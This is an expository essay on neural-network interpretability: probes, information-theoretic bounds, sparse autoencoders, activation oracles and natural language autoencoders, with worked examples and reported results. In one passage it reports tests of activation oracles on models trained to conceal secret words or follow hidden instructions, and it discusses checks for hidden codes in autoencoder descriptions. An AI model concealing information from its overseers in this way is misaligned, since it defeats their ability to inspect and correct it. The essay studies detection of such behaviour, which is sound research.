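Some of Brette's complaints are weaker for artificial networks than for brains. He mocks the coding picture as a bureaucratic model of the brain, in which each clerk reads a form, fills in another and passes it on. This is quite a good description of a simple layered network, where each layer passes its results to the next and reading an activation doesn't change it. When a language model writes, each word fragment it produces becomes part of its next input, which creates a loop, but the computation still proceeds in definite steps.

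His complaints about experimental details and about the key still apply to neural networks. A network's activations may correlate with a property only in the inputs researchers happened to try, and the researchers supply the labels.

In this case, the researcher is the reader. The homunculus objection doesn't apply to her, because she is outside the network and decodes its activations in the ordinary sense of the word. The objection becomes relevant if she then claims that the network itself reads what she decoded. To justify that claim, she needs an answer to Harnad's question about what the activations represent, and to whom.

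Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, suggests how to give one. Harding, a philosopher, divides a network in two at some layer. The upstream part turns the input into activations, and the downstream part turns those activations into an output. The activations represent a property of the input if they meet three conditions:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
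- **Use:** the network uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations can, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

On this account, the answer to "to whom?" is the downstream part of the network, which is not a homunculus because it only does arithmetic.

The information condition is the easiest to test, and it is the only one that the fidelity standard covers. Harding counts it as met if a probe can predict the property well enough from the activations for inputs that weren't used to train it. The use condition is harder to test, because researchers don't know how the downstream part extracts the information, if it does. Harding therefore considers every successful probe that could plausibly resemble the network's own method, and alters the activations so that all of these probes become less certain about the property. If the network then does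 its task worse, and nothing else about the activations has changed, it was using the information.

In Harding's example, BERT, a language model from Google, fills in the missing verb in "The man with the children … at us" and correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". If it does so because its activations represent which nouns are singular, removing that information should make it rate the two verbs about equally. But the same activations may also carry the grammatical structure of the sentence, and an alteration that damages that structure too would show little about the role of grammatical number. Harding also regards the choice of plausible probes as an open problem.

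The misrepresentation condition is meant to help explain failures. Harding imagines that BERT classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher explains this by saying the model represented "waltzes" as a verb. The explanation makes sense only if an internal state can be wrong about a word. Mutual information can't capture this kind of error. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) shows this with the example of someone wearing glasses that flip the view from left to right. At first the wearer reaches the wrong way. But if objects appear on either side equally often and the flip is perfectly reliable, the wearer's visual state carries 1 bit about where the object is, exactly as it would without the glasses, so the error shows only in how the wearer uses that information.

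Not everyone thinks that a state has to meet all of these conditions. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* adopts them for neural networks, but *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the misrepresentation condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. It also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes explanations less general. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) supports Harding's side with the example of a network that almost perfectly carries out a procedure for comparing inputs, but treats two different inputs as the same and therefore gives the wrong label. The misrepresentation condition is useful in practice whether or not it belongs in the definition, because a claim about what an activation represents should predict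 particular mistakes.

Neuroscientists have arrived at similar requirements. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, which *Nature Reviews Neuroscience* published in 2026, distinguish four kinds of evidence. They use the example of a person deciding whether to eat an apple. Let s be the ripeness of the apple, r the response of some neurons, and n another feature, such as colour. Three of the measures use Shannon's quantities:

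| Measure | Definition | What a value of 1 means |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | I(s;r) / H(s) | The response reveals exactly how ripe the apple is |
| Specificity | I(s;r) / H(r) | Ripeness accounts for all the variation in the response |
| Invariance | 1 − I(n;r\|s) / H(r\|s) | Colour makes no difference once ripeness is fixed |

Suppose that half the apples are ripe, and that the response has four equally common levels, two that occur only for ripe apples and two only for unripe ones. The response then carries all of the 1 bit of information in ripeness, so its sensitivity is 1. Only 1 of the response's own 2 bits of entropy is about ripeness, so its specificity is 0.5. If the response varies randomly between the two levels for each kind of apple, its invariance is 1. If red apples always produce the higher of the two levels and green ones the lower, and colour is unrelated to ripeness,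 its invariance is 0. A probe for ripeness would score perfectly in both cases.

The results also depend on which features the researchers think to include. If every ripe apple in the experiment is red and every unripe one green, neurons that respond only to colour will seem to respond to ripeness. Testing apples that stay green when ripe would expose the mistake. Brette's brainstem cells raised the same problem, and this kind of test offers a remedy. It is easier to apply to artificial networks because researchers choose the inputs.

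The remaining kind of evidence is functionality, meaning that later processes use the response. Pohl and colleagues, citing Brette's article, point out that use is causal, so correlation alone cannot prove it. The best evidence comes from changing the response directly while leaving the stimulus alone. In a 1990 experiment, Salzman and colleagues electrically stimulated monkey neurons that respond to a particular direction of motion, and the monkeys' reports of what they saw shifted towards that direction.

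Pohl and colleagues also describe two uses of a decoder, the neuroscientist's equivalent of a probe. A researcher who wants to know how much information is present should use the most powerful decoder available, as long as it doesn't just memorise its examples. But if the goal is to model how the brain itself reads the information, the researcher should restrict the decoder to what the next neurons could do, which often means a weighted sum. The same choice arises for artificial networks, because each unit in the next layer also starts by computing a weighted sum.

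## How do researchers read a network's activations, and how do they score the reading?

### Probes

To train a probe, researchers need inputs whose correct labels they already know. To find out whether BERT's activations reveal each word's part of speech, they run sentences labelled by linguists through BERT and save each word's activations with its label. A training program then adjusts the probe's weights, but not BERT's, until the probe predicts the labels well. The researchers then test the probe on new sentences. The simplest probes compute a weighted sum of the activations for each label and pick the label with the highest sum, while others are small networks with several layers.

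The usual score is accuracy, the share of test words that the probe labels correctly. High accuracy may mean little, because most words are nearly always the same part of speech, so a probe that can identify the word will usually label it correctly. Labeling requires information about the rest of the sentence only for words such as "love", which is a noun in "love is blind" and often a verb elsewhere.

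Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, treat a probe as a way to estimate mutual information. Let T be the part of speech and R the activations. The quantity they want is I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R). Researchers can estimate H(T) by counting labels, but H(T|R) depends on the true probability of each label given the activations, which nobody knows. The probe provides its own probabilities instead. Its cross-entropy, H_q(T|R), is the average of −log₂ q, where q is the probability it gave to the correct label. The true cross-entropy can't be lower than H(T|R), so

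I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T|R).

Suppose there are two equally common labels, so the label has 1 bit of entropy. A probe picks the right label 90% of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 90%. Its cross-entropy is 0.469 bits, so the activations carry at least 1 − 0.469 = 0.53 bits about the label. A second probe is also right 90% of the time but always gives its answer a probability of 99%. Its cross-entropy is higher, at 0.68 bits, because cross-entropy heavily penalizes confident mistakes. The second probe therefore shows only that the activations carry at least 0.32 bits about the label.

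For English, Pimentel and colleagues estimated H(T), the uncertainty about a word's part of speech, at 3.61 bits. Their probe of BERT left 0.23 bits of uncertainty, so the activations carried at least 3.38 bits of information about part of speech. They compared this with fastText, which gives each word the same list of numbers in every sentence. A probe of fastText left 0.39 bits, so the estimated benefit of BERT's access to the whole sentence was only 0.16 bits. In Basque, the probe of BERT did worse than the probe of fastText. If BERT's activations identify the word, they must hold at least as much information about its part of speech as a fixed list does, so the Basque result shows how much these estimates can understate the information in the activations.

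A better probe gives a tighter bound, so Pimentel and colleagues recommend the best-performing probe available, however complex. Many researchers prefer simple probes because a complex one might learn the task on its own, and some run control experiments to check for this.

The same mathematics undermines the whole exercise, however. BERT computes its activations from the sentence S and nothing else, so by the data processing inequality they can't carry more information about T than the sentence does. If no two sentences produce exactly the same activations, someone could in principle work back from the activations to the sentence, so they can't carry less information either. Therefore

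I(T;S) = I(T;BERT(S)).

Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, so we know the amount before training any probe. In one example, *Readout Representation* (2025) recovers a long passage about a snowboarding event from the activations in BERT's sixth layer. The recovered text matches the original almost word for word, apart from the capital letters, which that version of BERT ignores.

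BERT can change how easy the information is to extract. Pimentel and colleagues urge researchers to study this, but they don't say how to measure it. One rough test is a probe restricted to weighted sums. It still gives a valid lower bound on the mutual information, but if it fails, the information may simply be in another form.

### Meanings as directions

Weighted sums matter so much because most language models use them internally. These models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for each word fragment and update it layer by layer. The list has hundreds of numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer reads the list by taking weighted sums of it, then adds its own results. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this list the residual stream and describes it as a "communication channel",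 because it does no processing itself and all the layers communicate through it. What one layer adds stays there unless another layer cancels it.

Two activations can be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper, and a direction as an arrow. A weighted sum of the activations measures how far the point lies along the arrow. If an early layer writes along the same direction that a later layer reads, it can pass information to that layer without disturbing anything written at right angles to that direction. *Talking Heads* found early layers in two language models that passed features to later ones through small sets of directions.

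The individual numbers in the residual stream have no special status. As Elhage and colleagues point out, an engineer could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's behaviour. This suggests looking for meaning in directions instead of single activations. The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent features of their input as directions. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) popularised the phrase in machine learning.

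The residual stream has only as many directions at right angles to one another as it has numbers. Halfway through a transformer with 50 layers, the earlier layers together have about 100 times as many units as the stream has numbers. A network might represent more features by giving them directions that are not quite at right angles, which researchers call superposition.

A network can represent three features with only two numbers by setting the features' directions 120 degrees apart. If the first feature alone is present, at strength 1, reading along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Replacing negative values with zero gives 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the first two features are both present at strength 1, the same steps give 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the right features appear at half strength. If all three are present at strength 1, they cancel out, leaving the same activations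 as if none were. Superposition therefore works best when features seldom occur together.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) sets out the small networks that *Toy Models of Superposition* used to study this. With feature strengths f and a matrix W whose columns are the directions,

x = Wf, f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The network has to reproduce f after squeezing it into the shorter list x. As features became rarer, the trained networks packed more of them into the same space, in regular arrangements that included triangles and pentagons.

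It is harder to tell whether a layer of a real language model holds more features than dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that the answer depends on which features researchers list, how much error they tolerate and which decoders they allow. A simple probe may also fail to recover a feature that has its own direction. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes linear representation (how the activations are built) from linear accessibility (whether a weighted sum of the activations can recover a feature). In the triangle example, the two differ because the features interfere with each other.

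### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only the properties that researchers think to ask about. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a dictionary of directions without any labels, by trying to rebuild each activation vector from a few of them. *SAE-RNA* (2025), which applies the method to a model of RNA sequences, gives the traditional equations, written here with b_e and b_d for the two added constants:

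f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first line turns the activations x into a much longer list of feature strengths f. The second adds up the dictionary's directions, which are the columns of W_d, each weighted by its feature's strength. The loss is the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths, so training pushes most of them to zero. A larger λ makes fewer features active for each input but worsens the reconstruction.

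The penalty also makes the active features too weak. If x consists of one feature with strength 3, and its direction has length 1, the loss for a reconstructed strength s is (3 − s)² + λs. With λ = 1, this is lowest at s = 2.5. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) lists this shrinkage as a known defect of the original design. A newer design, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths.

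Researchers usually report how good the reconstruction is as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (sum of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (sum of ‖x − x̄‖²),

where x̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that returns the average every time scores 0. Imagine a residual stream of two numbers that takes the values (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1). The average is (0, 0), and the squared distances from it add up to 404. Now suppose an autoencoder reproduces the first number perfectly and always returns zero for the second. Its squared errors add up to 4, so it explains 1 − 4/404, or 99%, of the variance. Yet it has lost the second number completely, and a later layer might depend on it.

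Something similar happens in real models. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in the middle layers of ten models, a few enormous activations put between 70% and 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. Their autoencoders for one of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B, explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. If the dominant direction has a share w of the variance and the autoencoder reproduces it almost perfectly, the unexplained fraction of the remaining variance is roughly the reported unexplained fraction divided by 1 − w.

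A good reconstruction also doesn't determine which features the dictionary contains. Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations from different random starting points. Of the 50 features whose removal most harmed the model's predictions, an average of 47 had no close match in another run. One feature can reproduce the dominant direction in the activations, but so can several that point partly along it, if their perpendicular components cancel. Removing that direction before training and adding it back afterwards made the most important features much more consistent, but only 44% to 68% of features across the whole dictionary had a match.

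The error an autoencoder leaves has structure. Using weighted sums of the entries of x, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, could predict between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error x − x̂, depending on the autoencoder. Shrinkage wasn't the main reason. Larger autoencoders also tended to do badly on the same passages as smaller ones. As dictionaries grew, the part of the error that weighted sums could not predict stayed about the same size in the middle layers, which suggests that a bigger dictionary alone won't eliminate it.

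Researchers would like to know whether the features are the ones the network uses, but they have no list of true features to check against. *SAEBench* (2025) offers a set of substitute scores because many researchers were optimising the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, despite its known limitations. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested six of these scores, some of them on artificial activations made from 16,384 known directions. At some settings, two of the scores fell as autoencoders were trained for longer. The most reliable was a probing score that covered 113 datasets, but none of the six distinguished between autoencoders as consistently as squared error did. Squared error is therefore convenient to optimise, but it may not measure whether the network uses the features.

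### Putting features into words

A sparse autoencoder produces thousands of numbered features, and someone still has to find out what each one responds to. OpenAI automated an earlier version of this job, for individual units, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). GPT-4 wrote a label for each of 307,200 units in GPT-2, based on passages of text and the unit's activations on them. GPT-4 then used only the label to predict the unit's activations on other text, and the score measured how well the predictions matched the real values.

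More than 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audited the best 0.6% and found that when a label implied that a unit would be active, the unit was active only 64% of the time (a precision of 0.64). OpenAI warned that the labels describe correlations. A unit that responds to full stops might help the model capitalize the next word or count sentences, and the label "full stops" would score the same either way.

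*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) extended the approach to sparse autoencoders. In the version Chanin tested, one language model writes the label and another uses that label to predict whether the feature is active on unseen examples. A widely used autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 scored 0.839, and repeating the test with different random choices changed the score very little.

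### Asking questions about activations

Some newer systems skip the dictionary and train a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model they want to study. They give it a question with placeholder symbols in front, such as whether a passage has a positive sentiment, and add an activation vector v to the copy's own activations h at each placeholder:

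h′ = h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖.

The scaling makes v the same length as h. Training used about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the instructions a model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and tasks that involved predicting the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to conceal information. Some of these models gave hints about a word, such as "moon", without using it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading the model's internals. On another test, in which models followed hidden instructions, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52%.

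A right answer does not show how the oracle arrived at it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer the question from that, as any reader of that text could. This is less of a worry for the secret words, which did not appear in the prompts. A wrong answer is also hard to interpret. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) points out that the activations may contain information that the oracle can't put into words.

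### From activations to text and back

Asking a question can also suggest an answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a system, developed at the AI company Anthropic, that avoids this problem because it asks no question. The system has two parts, both based on the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation vector into a few short paragraphs of English, and the reconstructor tries to reproduce the vector from those paragraphs alone. The English text takes the place of the sparse autoencoder's feature strengths.

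Training begins with passages of text that Anthropic's model Claude has summarised. The verbaliser learns to produce the summary from the activations at the end of the passage, and the reconstructor learns to produce those activations from the summary. After this stage, the reconstructions explain about 30% to 40% of the variance. The two parts then train together. The verbaliser produces several descriptions of each activation vector, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to produce descriptions like those that led to the smallest errors. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the reward for vectors of length 1 as −2(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the original and the reconstruction. A perfect match scores 0, a vector at right angles scores −2 and an opposite one scores −4. The finished systems for three Claude models explained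 60% to 80% of the variance.

The descriptions have led to discoveries. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data, and found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not.

But many statements in the descriptions are false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* quotes figures showing that 64% of the Opus 4.6 system's claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28% of its claims about particular names and 24% of its claims about details. The system's reconstructions explained 61% of the variance.

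Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that training rewards text that identifies an activation vector, whether or not the text describes it correctly. Suppose a verbaliser wrote "cat" wherever "dog" would be right, and vice versa. A reconstructor trained on these descriptions could learn the swap and reconstruct the activations just as well. Only the initial summaries and a penalty for straying from their style favour ordinary English.

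*How robust are natural language autoencoders* comes close to testing this. Its main system began training with Claude's honest descriptions, and a second began with descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. By the end, the first explained 70% of the variance and the second 68%, although 99.3% of the second system's claims were implausible. Training on reconstruction also reduced the first system's share of plausible claims from 21% to 7.6%. Both systems may have scored well partly because they usually quoted the last words of the passage correctly, and those words alone reveal a good deal about the activations. The experiment used one fairly small model, Qwen2.5-7B.

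Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the descriptions contained a hidden code. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced the explained variance only slightly, so the information lies mostly in what the sentences mean and not in odd choices of wording. This rules out some kinds of code, but one that consistently swapped cats and dogs would survive translation. They also found that deleting true claims usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, though not reliably enough to check individual claims.

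Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tracked several abilities during training. Everything they measured improved at first. After about 100 rounds, the descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period or a plausible method for solving a mathematics problem, even as reconstruction kept improving. This may be because the words that are most useful for rebuilding an activation vector are not always the ones that best help a person understand the model.

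Their most interesting result concerns information that a model has but can't easily report. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book or a writer's native language. It usually did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the original text. The descriptions put the information into a form the model could use more easily. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, because everything the activations held about the writer came from the text or the model's training.

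### Which of these scores are Shannon's?

Of these scores, only the bound on mutual information that comes from a probe's cross-entropy measures information in Shannon's strict sense. It is measured in bits and applies to the kinds of text in the test. Accuracy is related to this bound, but the two probes that were both right 90% of the time show that the two measures are different.

Explained variance measures how close a reconstruction is to the original activations, not how much information it preserves. In the example with two numbers, each number has two equally likely values and so carries 1 bit. The autoencoder that keeps the first number and loses the second preserves half of the information but explains 99% of the variance. If the second number were ten times as large, it would still carry 1 bit, but losing it would reduce the explained variance to 50%.

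Explained variance is connected to Shannon's 1948 paper, which covers how many bits a code needs to keep the average squared error below a chosen limit. For independent, normally distributed numbers, the answer is ½ log₂(variance/error) bits per number, so explaining 75% of the variance takes 1 bit and explaining 99% takes about 3.3. Researchers who report explained variance without counting the bits in the features or text give the error but not the length of the code. The "communication channel" inside a transformer is less closely related to Shannon's work, because Elhage and colleagues measure its bandwidth by how many numbers it holds, whereas Shannon measured a channel's capacity in bits and allowed for noise.

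Researchers score labels and oracles by comparing predictions or answers with facts they can check. These scores resemble Shannon's work only in that they measure whether something was transmitted correctly. Judging whether a description's claims are true is even less like Shannon's work, because it depends on what the words mean. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also relies on meaning when it tells the public that activations "encode Claude's thoughts". A high reconstruction score can't support that claim, because descriptions that are almost entirely false can score nearly as high.

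## Does information that can be read out play a part in what the network does?

A hypothetical network takes three random bits, a, b and c, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. It has two hidden units. The comparison unit holds a XOR b, which is 1 if a and b differ and 0 if they match. The copy unit holds c. The output repeats the comparison unit's value and does not use the copy unit.

A probe can read c perfectly from the copy unit, so the hidden activations carry the full 1 bit of information about c. But setting the copy unit to 0 for every input does not change the network's outputs.

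The opposite is true of a. When a is 0, the comparison unit equals b, and when a is 1, it equals 1 − b. Either way, it is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The hidden activations therefore carry no information about a, and no probe for a can do better than chance. Yet flipping a always flips the output. So high fidelity is neither sufficient nor necessary for a property to matter to what a network does.

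Shannon's measures can deal with a if we take b into account. Wibral, Lizier and Priesemann (2014), in *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence*, define the conditional mutual information between X and Y, given Z, as

I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z).

Let h be the comparison unit's activation. Someone who knows only b is still completely uncertain about a, so H(a|b) = 1 bit. Someone who knows both b and h can work out a, so H(a|h,b) = 0 and I(a;h|b) = 1 bit. But the researcher has to know to take b into account, and 100 other properties have about 10³⁰ possible combinations. A probe for whether a and b differ would also work, but only someone who already suspected what the network computes would think of training it.

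No such refinement helps with c, because the hidden activations do contain information about c. That information is irrelevant only because the copy unit has no effect on the output, and measuring the activations can't reveal that.

### Checking the probe

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to check whether a probe has simply learned the task on its own. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech label, which it kept wherever it appeared. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which label. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real labels and on the random ones its selectivity. They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model:

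| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sums | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| Small network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on real grammar, but the one with 1,000 units memorises so well that its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer seems to represent grammar best. Probes that used weighted sums were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). The first layer's accuracy may be higher only because that layer makes it easier to identify each word.

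Pimentel and colleagues object that the random task isn't much like language, because even a word such as "love" has only one label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also challenges the task, because its prompt-based probe scored 74.5% on the random labels even though another test suggested that it was the least able to learn a task by itself. Each word determines its random label, so activations that identify the word also contain information about the label, which Hewitt and Liang had assumed they couldn't.

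*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead counting the bits needed to send someone the labels, including the bits that describe the probe. A probe that memorises thousands of arbitrary labels then takes more bits to describe than one that applies a simple rule, because its description has to list those labels.

Researchers still use control tasks, and have adapted them. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will lead to a correct answer when inserted into another run. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. To rule this out, the researchers trained control probes with labels shuffled among states from the same position. All 50 real probes in the main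 comparison beat their controls.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode a property. That may be right, but the network might still not use the property. A probe for c in the three-bit network would pass any fair control, because the copy unit contains c.

### Present but unused

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained some networks only on pairs of sentences whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help to distinguish the answers. They then used probes to look for tense in the networks' activations.

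In one design, the probe identified the tense of new sentences 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of text in mixed tenses. Guessing would score 50%. Much of the information came from the ready-made word vectors that the networks started with. When the networks started with random vectors instead, accuracy fell to about 63%, but was again almost the same whether or not tense could have helped.

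Ravichander and colleagues also trained networks on an artificial task, judging whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. The letter c appeared at random in half of the strings and was irrelevant to the answer, yet a probe could tell well above chance whether a string contained it. Networks with fewer units retained less of this irrelevant information. A network with spare capacity may therefore keep information just because nothing in training removes it. These were small networks of older designs, but modern transformers have far more capacity.

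In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed information that probes can read from BERT to test whether BERT uses it. They trained a probe that uses weighted sums to predict, for example, each word's part of speech. They then removed the part of BERT's activations that lay along the directions the probe relied on, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until no probe of this kind could do better than always guessing the most common label. Finally, they passed the altered activations to the part of BERT that predicts words. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly, an easy task because the words were visible in its input.

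| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

The probe could read the starts of phrases well, but removing that information did not hurt BERT's accuracy. Removing part of speech reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of random directions did, and giving BERT the correct part of speech afterwards restored its accuracy to 92.7%. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues tested, there was almost no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much removing it reduced accuracy, though six is a small number.

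The result for grammatical relations is less convincing. This version of BERT has 768 activations per word fragment, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30, and removing 738 random ones was almost as harmful. The result for phrases does not show that BERT never uses information about phrases. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used it. Their method also removes only what weighted sums can find, so information in another form could survive.

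They write that if a probe does no better than chance, the model can't be using the information. This needs qualifying. In the three-bit network, a probe for *a* fails completely on the hidden units, so there is nothing to remove, but *a* still affects every output through the comparison.

### Features of networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took Pythia, a family of language models, and replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread. The resulting networks can't predict text. The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders on these networks' activations and scored automatically generated labels for a sample of the features.

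In the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. The scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each word fragment a different random vector every time it appeared. In the smallest models, the random networks scored somewhat lower than the trained ones.

The random networks had features for words such as "tasks", "small" and "trainers". This is less mysterious than it sounds. A random network turns the same word into much the same activations each time, so an autoencoder can find a direction for it. Suppose the input x is a mixture of a few features from a long list, so that x = Dz, where z holds the strengths of the features and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by any matrix of weights W gives

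Wx = (WD)z.

A layer of random weights changes only the directions, not the strengths z, so an autoencoder can find the features after the layer for the same reason it could find them before. Replacing negative numbers with zero complicates the algebra, but in Heap and colleagues' simulations, random networks that did this seemed to preserve the pattern or even strengthen it.

In their later layers, the trained networks did have features that the random ones lacked. These features responded to a wider range of words and could still have accurate labels, whereas the random networks' features mostly responded to one or a few word fragments. Heap and colleagues argue only that a high average score isn't evidence that an autoencoder has found something the network learned.

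A year later, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. In their most successful version, each direction in the dictionary started at random and could move only a limited distance during training. This version scored 0.87 for label accuracy, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder. It scored 0.73, against 0.72 for the ordinary one, on a test of whether editing features could change one fact about a city and leave others alone.

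This result is weaker than it first appears because the directions were not entirely random. Korznikov and colleagues required each one to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so it could turn by up to about 37 degrees. A direction of length 1 could therefore gain a component of up to 0.6 perpendicular to its starting point, which leaves a lot of room for learning. When they fixed the directions completely, the share of variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58 in one comparison, and the editing score fell to about 0.6. Those scores are surprisingly high for random directions, but lower than those of a trained autoencoder.

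Their other experiment is stronger evidence against explained variance as a measure. They made artificial activations by mixing 3,200 known features in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 features present at a time and some much more common than others. Four autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three found only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them the most common ones, and the fourth found 43%.

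### Maps, game boards and orbits

Some probes read out a model of the world. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It never saw a board, but probes could recover the positions of the pieces from its activations. When they changed the activations so that the probes read out a different board, the network's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on the new board. This shift is good evidence that the network used the information about the board, and much stronger evidence than the probes' accuracy alone.

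Without such an intervention, a world model that can be read out may have little influence on behaviour. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on directions for journeys through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. Each example gave a start, a destination and a series of turns. One transformer trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new journeys. A probe could read the current intersection from its activations 91% of the time, compared with 10% for an untrained transformer.

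Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the transformer behaved as if it had a map. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations should be possible from there. The transformer scored only 0.10 out of 1 on this test. It also handled detours poorly. Without detours, 99% of its routes were valid. This fell to 69% when 1% of its turns were replaced with other legal ones, and to 8% when 10% were replaced.

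A transformer trained on random wanderings did better, scoring 0.50 on the test with two routes. Even when the experimenters replaced half of its turns, 97% of its journeys were valid. A probe could read its location 99% of the time. The two transformers' probe scores differ by only eight percentage points, so they are a poor guide to how differently the transformers behave.

Checking whether each next move is legal can be even less informative. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A player who picks columns at random, without looking at the board, makes an illegal move only by picking a full column. On a board with 1,000 rows, that player's next move is legal in more than 99% of positions.

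Vafa and colleagues applied their tests to two of Li and colleagues' Othello networks. The network trained on artificial games did well and could recover from forced moves. The one trained on championship games often treated the same board differently depending on the moves that led to it, and it failed as soon as the experimenters forced an unexpected move. Earlier tests, including the probe for the board, had shown little difference between the two networks.

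In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested which assumptions shape how a network learns a new task. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems until its predictions explained over 99.99% of the variance in the planets' positions. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which under Newton's law is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. When they searched for a formula that matched the transformer's force predictions, they got nonsense such as F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and a different formula for each sample of solar systems. When they did the same for a comparison model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, they got Newton's law every time.

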